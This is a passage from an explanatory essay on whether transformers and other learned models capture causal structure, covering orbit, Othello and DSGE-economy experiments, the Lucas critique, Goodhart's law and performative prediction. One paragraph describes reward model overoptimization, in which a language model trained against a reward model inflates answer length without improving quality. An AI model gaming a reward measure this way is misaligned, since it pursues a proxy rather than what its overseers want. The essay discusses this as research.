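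A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens (the units of data the model reads). It had 109 million parameters. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then fine-tuned the model, training it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions in each of five samples. They found five different formulas, all wrong, and three left out distance. The task was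 feasible, since a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on records of Othello games. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When they were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. These results suggest that the networks had kept only the information they needed to predict the next move. By Marschak's maxim, that is sensible when the question is known in advance, but a model trained this way may lack the information needed to answer a different question.

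Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included plenty of physics. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten unlabelled force values, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Newer models have replaced all three, and failing to recognise an unlabelled quantity is weaker evidence than failing to apply a law the model has been told to use.

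### Did the model lack the law, or did the test destroy it?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the model's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that favour some patterns over others. They made three changes:

- **Smoothness.** The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, its internal map of positions was too distorted to give reliable distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead.
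- **Stability.** With continuous coordinates, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding noise to the training inputs taught the model to correct such errors.
- **Locality.** In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next one over a short interval. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the model to two past positions.

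Linear probes test what a model has learned by checking whether a weighted sum of its internal activity matches a given quantity. When the model was given two past positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The model given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. A developer who chose between the two models on predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents the force less precisely.

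The difference would matter if a passing object knocked the planet off course. A model that fits one ellipse to all the past positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, whereas a model that calculates the force from recent positions could follow the new orbit almost at once. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they call this speculation. In their simplified data, every star had the same gravitational pull. The limit of two positions works much like an economist's identifying assumption, because although it contains little information about gravity itself, someone had to know that a short history was enough.

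Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original kind of model had learned much of the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment, froze the trained network and used a linear probe to estimate the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe applied directly to the input positions reached only 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy.

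Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, although the original training data had covered a wide range. With only one mass, the network could reduce its error by discarding information about speed and distance. This explanation fits the solar-system test, which had only one star, but it fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing that test's star masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

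Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied a network that had failed to learn to predict supernova explosions. A probe of the frozen network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning cut this to 18%, because it let the network learn the answer during the test.

But as Vafa and colleagues had already objected, a probe can show only that a quantity is recoverable from a network, not that the network uses it. Even the frozen orbit model's force estimates were off by about 25% on average, so it represented the law approximately at best. Stronger evidence would come from changing the internal representation and checking whether the predictions change to match. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier experiment that did this with a network trained on Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of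 the board, its predicted moves changed accordingly, even for boards outside its training data. That network therefore did use its representation of the board for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues' results concern whether such networks use the whole board when they learn a new task.

Better inductive biases can't replace missing information. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physically Viable World Models* that physical systems can look identical but behave differently under intervention. A full box and an empty one look the same in a video until someone pushes them. This is Koopmans's observational equivalence again. A model trained only on videos of boxes at rest has the same problem as a forecaster whose records cover a single tax rate.

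### Forty policy evaluations

Language models' training data also includes a great deal of economics, including studies of what particular policies did. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 published policy evaluations, using five styles of prompt and ten repetitions. Some questions needed a yes or no answer. The harder ones asked whether an outcome rose, fell or did not change significantly, so random guessing would score 33%. Some of the evaluations had counter-intuitive findings. For example, one found that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more parents late.

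| Model | Rise, fall or no change | The same, counter-intuitive findings only | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

The models were right 79.6% of the time overall. On the harder questions, they scored 69% for counter-intuitive findings and 68.2% for obvious ones, so counter-intuitive findings were not harder as a group. But asking a model to reason step by step raised accuracy by only 13.8 percentage points on counter-intuitive findings, compared with 26.7 on obvious ones. The models scored lowest on two counter-intuitive findings, with 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increased violent crime.

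The wording of the prompt mattered more. Accuracy on the harder questions fell from 72% to 34.2% when the prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A drop almost to the level of guessing suggests that the models' causal judgments were unstable, although a person might also reasonably give some weight to such a consensus.

The models did no better on heavily cited studies, which Yanjie He takes as evidence that they were not simply recalling results. This evidence is weak, because there were only 40 cases and all were prominent enough that they probably appeared in the training data. The tests date from May 2026 and do not cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. Even a perfect score would not answer Marschak's question, because these policies had already been tried and economists had published the results.

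## Learned models under new policies and under optimization

Economists can check a forecast for an untried policy only in a simulated economy, where they can impose the policy and compare the forecast with the result. In December 2025, the economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas ran this kind of test in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?* They used a New Keynesian model, a DSGE model in which monetary policy affects output as well as inflation because prices adjust slowly. They simulated it with many combinations of parameters, trained a transformer on the results, and tested the transformer on combinations that were not in the training data.

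The transformer predicted inflation, the interest rate and the output gap from the economy's parameters, its latest data and the random shocks. The output gap is the difference between actual output and the level it would reach if prices adjusted freely. Over 50 periods, the predictions stayed close to the true paths. They matched the turning points and only slightly understated the extreme peaks and falls.

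Gupta and Imas then applied one shock at a time to the economy and traced the response. The transformer usually got the initial direction right and the size roughly right, but its predicted responses oscillated and overshot, sometimes switching sign. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised, fitted to past values of the variables, had a mean squared error about ten times as large and greatly overstated the initial responses.

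Gupta and Imas concluded that the Lucas critique still applies to transformers but is weaker in practice, because some of what the models learn carries over to nearby policy regimes. A central bank might accept a transformer's answer about whether a rate rise will lower inflation, but it could not rely on the model to predict when inflation will start rising again.

### What the transformer already had

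A December 2025 post on the blog Why Macro, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, objected that real economists observe neither the true parameters nor the shocks. A DSGE model is a function of the two, so a network that receives both only has to learn that function.

Lucas's Phillips curve shows how much it helps a network to receive policy parameters as inputs. The curve's slope was 2/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of general inflation. Suppose a network trains on simulated economies in which σ² is 1, 2, 5 or 9, and σ² is one of its inputs. The slopes in its training data are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.2, and it can interpolate a slope of about 0.5 for an economy in which σ² is 3. The network has learned how behaviour depends on policy, as Lucas recommended, but it relied on policy variation that the simulator supplied. An economist with records from a single regime would have only one slope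 to learn from.

The post's other objection was that the test parameters came from the same distribution as the training parameters, so the test hardly required extrapolation. When Apoorva Lal moved the test parameters further from the training range, both the forecasts and the predicted responses got worse.

Gupta and Imas replied that the network still had to learn how parameters and data map to a forecast, because nothing in its design assumes a linear economy. They also acknowledged that a linear statistical model should already fit this economy well, which suggests that much of the transformer's tenfold advantage came from its extra inputs.

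They then trained a transformer on outcomes alone and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates its estimate of a system's hidden state after each observation. The transformer's error was substantially lower. The Why Macro post accepted that this version used only information an economist could have, but called the result unsurprising, because the filter had only one sequence of data to learn from. The simulated economy's coefficients also drifted over time, so neither method was likely to do well.

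A more sympathetic reply, *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, cites the "bitter lesson" of AI research that general methods given more computing power tend to beat hand-coded expertise. Chess programs that searched deeper, for instance, beat programs built on grandmasters' rules of thumb. But a chess program can play millions of games under rules that never change, while a macroeconomist has at most a few hundred quarters of data from one history.

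In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), Siddhartha Chib and Fei Tan tried to make up for this shortage by training a transformer on real data mixed with millions of artificial histories generated by an estimated DSGE model. According to the Why Macro post, simulations made up 90% of the training data. The transformer correctly predicted that near-zero interest rates would persist, although little of the real data came from such periods. But it confidently predicted extreme deflation just when inflation was rising faster than at any time since the 1980s. This test of forecasting provides little evidence of how the transformer would perform under a new policy rule.

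### Changing the rule

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested learned models on changed rules directly. Xu's benchmark, DSGE-Gym, contains eight simulated economies. The most basic has 11 variables, including output, capital and government spending. The test has four steps:

1. Xu simulates 5,000 quarters with ordinary shocks and one policy rule. Government spending averages about 20% of output, and 90% of any departure from that average carries over to the next quarter.
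2. A network learns to predict the next quarter's variables from recent ones and the next quarter's shocks. It doesn't receive the policy rule as an input.
3. Xu tests the network on 1,000 quarters with shocks five times the usual size. A separate test of 1,000 quarters raises average spending by a quarter and its carry-over to 97%.
4. Xu trains the same kind of network again on a broader set of 5,000 quarters, which includes larger shocks and four other versions of the policy, and repeats the tests.

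The table gives the transformer's errors in five of the economies. An error of 1 is as large as a typical fluctuation in the original training data. On new data from the original regime, errors in the main economies ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08.

| Economy and change of policy | Changed rule, narrow training | Changed rule, broad training | Extreme shocks, narrow training | Extreme shocks, broad training |
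|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: higher government spending | 2.913 | 0.297 | 3.824 | 1.498 |
| New Keynesian: stronger response to inflation | 0.194 | 0.140 | 4.330 | 2.009 |
| Job search: higher unemployment benefit | 4.230 | 0.146 | 3.678 | 2.875 |
| Climate: higher carbon tax | 6.912 | 0.308 | 4.404 | 6.522 |
| Firm entry: lower cost of starting a firm | 15.114 | 0.297 | 3.928 | 5.209 |

Higher spending moved the basic economy into states that the narrow training data had not covered, and the transformer's predictions failed. Training on broader data cut the error by about 90%. In the New Keynesian economy, the central bank doubled its response to inflation, which kept the economy closer to its usual state. Conditions therefore stayed similar to those in the training data, and the transformer's error was small even without broader training.

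People in the New Keynesian economy change their decisions when the central bank becomes stricter, which is the response Lucas had in mind. Yet the transformer lost little accuracy. The largest errors in DSGE-Gym therefore seem to come mainly from unfamiliar states and less from changed behaviour. But the error of 0.194 may look smaller than it is, because Xu measured it against fluctuations under the old rule, and the economy probably fluctuates less under the new one.

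Having the right structure didn't guarantee good predictions either. Xu also tested a linearized version of the basic economy's true model, which replaces its curves with straight lines drawn around the usual state. Under extreme shocks its error was about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a simple neural network trained only on ordinary data. The straight lines approximated the curves poorly so far from the usual state.

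Broad training made the transformer less accurate under extreme shocks in the climate and firm-entry economies. It also raised the transformer's changed-rule error from 0.156 to 0.251 in a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank. Xu suggests that the network was too small to learn such a wide range of conditions.

The broad training set included four policies, one of which was the policy used in the test. The fall from 2.913 to 0.297 therefore shows that a transformer can learn a policy's effects from examples, but not that it can predict the effects of a policy absent from its training data. Xu proposes a stricter test that leaves the tested policy out of training, but does not report results for it. Another proposed test would check whether equally varied data from a non-structural source work just as well.

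The simulator is also correct by construction, since the same equations generate the training data and the test answers. For a real economy, examples of behavior under an untried rule would have to come from a model that might be wrong, and no existing data could show whether the model was wrong.

### When a prediction becomes a target

An AI system can also use a learned model to search for the action with the best predicted result. This search may lead the system into conditions where the model's predictions fail.

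Suppose a pupil's knowledge, z, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The pupil's later performance at work, y, equals z. The pupil's exam score, x, equals z plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The covariance of x and y is 1 and the variance of x is 2, so a regression of y on x has a slope of 0.5.

If an employer finds a pupil who scored 2, the regression correctly predicts that y will be 1 on average. If a teacher changes a pupil's score to 10, the regression predicts y = 5, but y does not change, because the teacher has changed x without changing z. More records of ordinary exams would make the estimated slope more precise but would not correct this error.

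Now suppose a school has 10 hours to spend and wants to maximize the regression's prediction of performance. Ten hours of teaching raise z by 1, which raises the score by 1, the prediction by 0.5 and true performance by 1. Ten hours of practising exam tricks raise the score by 10 and the prediction by 5, so the school will choose the tricks even though they leave true performance unchanged.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The altered exam score is an example of one of these, causal Goodhart, in which an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal.

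*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. Training the language model to raise its score could then make its answers longer without making them better.

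In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which its relation to the goal held. Suppose the treasury in the monopolist example has tried only taxes between 0 and 1. Revenue from a tax t is t(4 − t/2), which looks almost like a straight line over that range and reaches 3.5 at a tax of 1. If the treasury extends that line, it will predict revenue of 28 at a tax of 8, but the actual revenue would be zero because the firm would sell nothing. The treasury could discover this error by trying higher taxes, but collecting more genuine exam scores would not show the effect of altering a score.

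Even choosing among existing cases can backfire if the measurement errors are sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. In the exam example, if the errors are normally distributed, picking pupils with higher scores still yields better workers on average, though the improvement is smaller than the difference in scores. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, higher scores go with worse results among the top-scoring cases.

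Manheim and Garrabrant say the Lucas critique is closely related to Goodhart's law. The exam example is simpler than Lucas's problem because the regression fails even if nobody reacts to the teacher's action.

### Predictions that change the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies cases in which using a predictive model changes the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

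Their formulas, applied to a group of risky borrowers, show what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model. Suppose 70% would default if the bank charged them the standard rate. Each percentage point by which the predicted risk exceeds 50% raises the interest rate enough to add 0.2 points to the actual risk:

actual risk = 70% + 0.2 × (predicted risk − 50%).

The bank first predicts that 70% of borrowers will default, and 74% do. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 75%, and 75% default. Perdomo and colleagues call this prediction performatively stable because retraining on the resulting data gives the same prediction.

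A performatively optimal prediction has the smallest error after accounting for its own effect on the data. If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the stable prediction has an average squared error of 0.1875. The optimal prediction, 83.3%, leads 76.7% of borrowers to default and lowers the average squared error to 0.1833. It overstates the risk, but the higher interest rate causes more defaults, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The prediction is optimal only in terms of error, and it leaves borrowers worse off.

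Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable prediction if the loss function is suitably curved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal predictions are close together. Retraining may never converge if these conditions don't hold.

Stable predictions can also have large errors. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average, and the forecasts seem to match the data. Yet the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecast were always 0%, the event would happen 1% of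 the time and the average squared error would be 0.01.

Perdomo considers this problem central to the Lucas critique. Retraining, like the constant re-estimation Lucas described, can make a model accurate under the current policy without showing what would happen under another. To find the optimal prediction, the bank has to know how the interest rate affects default.

The 2020 framework also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. That assumption fails for Lucas's sellers while they are still getting used to higher inflation.

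### Self-confirming beliefs

When a prediction is stable, the resulting data give the forecaster no reason to change it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a similar situation in game theory. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

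In a later paper, *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine compared this kind of error with the one Lucas described. In their first example, a peasant can eat some seed, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A ruler takes 1 unit of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 on average, so the peasant plants. An econometrician sees that high taxes raise 4 and low taxes raise 1, and recommends high taxes every year. The ruler follows this advice, so the peasant eats the seed and revenue falls to zero. This is the mistake Lucas warned of, but the ruler can discover it from the lost revenue.

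In the second example, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one of them refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. An economist who studies the records concludes that a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if both countries refused, the investor would have no better option and would still invest in both. The combined gain to each country and its investor would be 4 instead of 3. An international agency that trusts the records will never try a joint refusal, so it will never learn that it is wrong. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that escaping such an equilibrium takes enough experimentation with actions that seem inferior.

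The same problem can arise in computation. Andreas Schaab and Simon Scheidegger, in *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), use neural networks to solve DSGE models. A solution fitted only to the states that its own simulations visit can be wrong in other states, and the simulations may never reveal the error. They therefore also impose the model's equilibrium conditions at off-path states, which are absent or very rare in the training data. They can do this because they know the equations. An AI system that learns about its environment from experience may have no equations to check, so it would have to visit those states or get data about them from elsewhere.

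In September 2026, Thomas Sargent, a 2011 Nobel laureate in economics who helped develop rational expectations, compared current AI to Kepler, who described how the planets move without knowing why (Zhao Guangli, 2026, *Nobel laureate Sargent: AI is still at the “Kepler stage”*). Sargent warned that models that perform very well in familiar conditions may fail when the environment changes.

He had explained the connection with economics more fully in a lecture in Shanghai that July, which NTU Singapore (2026) summarised in *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI*. He described an AI world model as a set of learned probability distributions. In a rational expectations equilibrium, everyone shares one such model and it is correct. But economists who assume this are assuming that people know about events they could never learn about from the economy's own data, and the assumption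 matters most for policies without precedent.

Sargent said that decades of research on adaptive agents, much of it his own, had found that such agents do not generally converge to rational expectations. They usually end up in self-confirming equilibria, where their beliefs are right about what they often observe but may be wrong about what they rarely see. He and Lars Peter Hansen developed robust control for decision-makers who distrust their own models. These decision-makers consider a range of models close to their preferred one and choose the action with the best worst-case result.

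That protects against errors only within the chosen range. For instance, an AI agent that had learned to set the monopolist's tax would see its forecasts of output confirmed every year. If it also believed that breaking up the monopoly would change nothing, it would have no reason to try it and would never find out that it was wrong.
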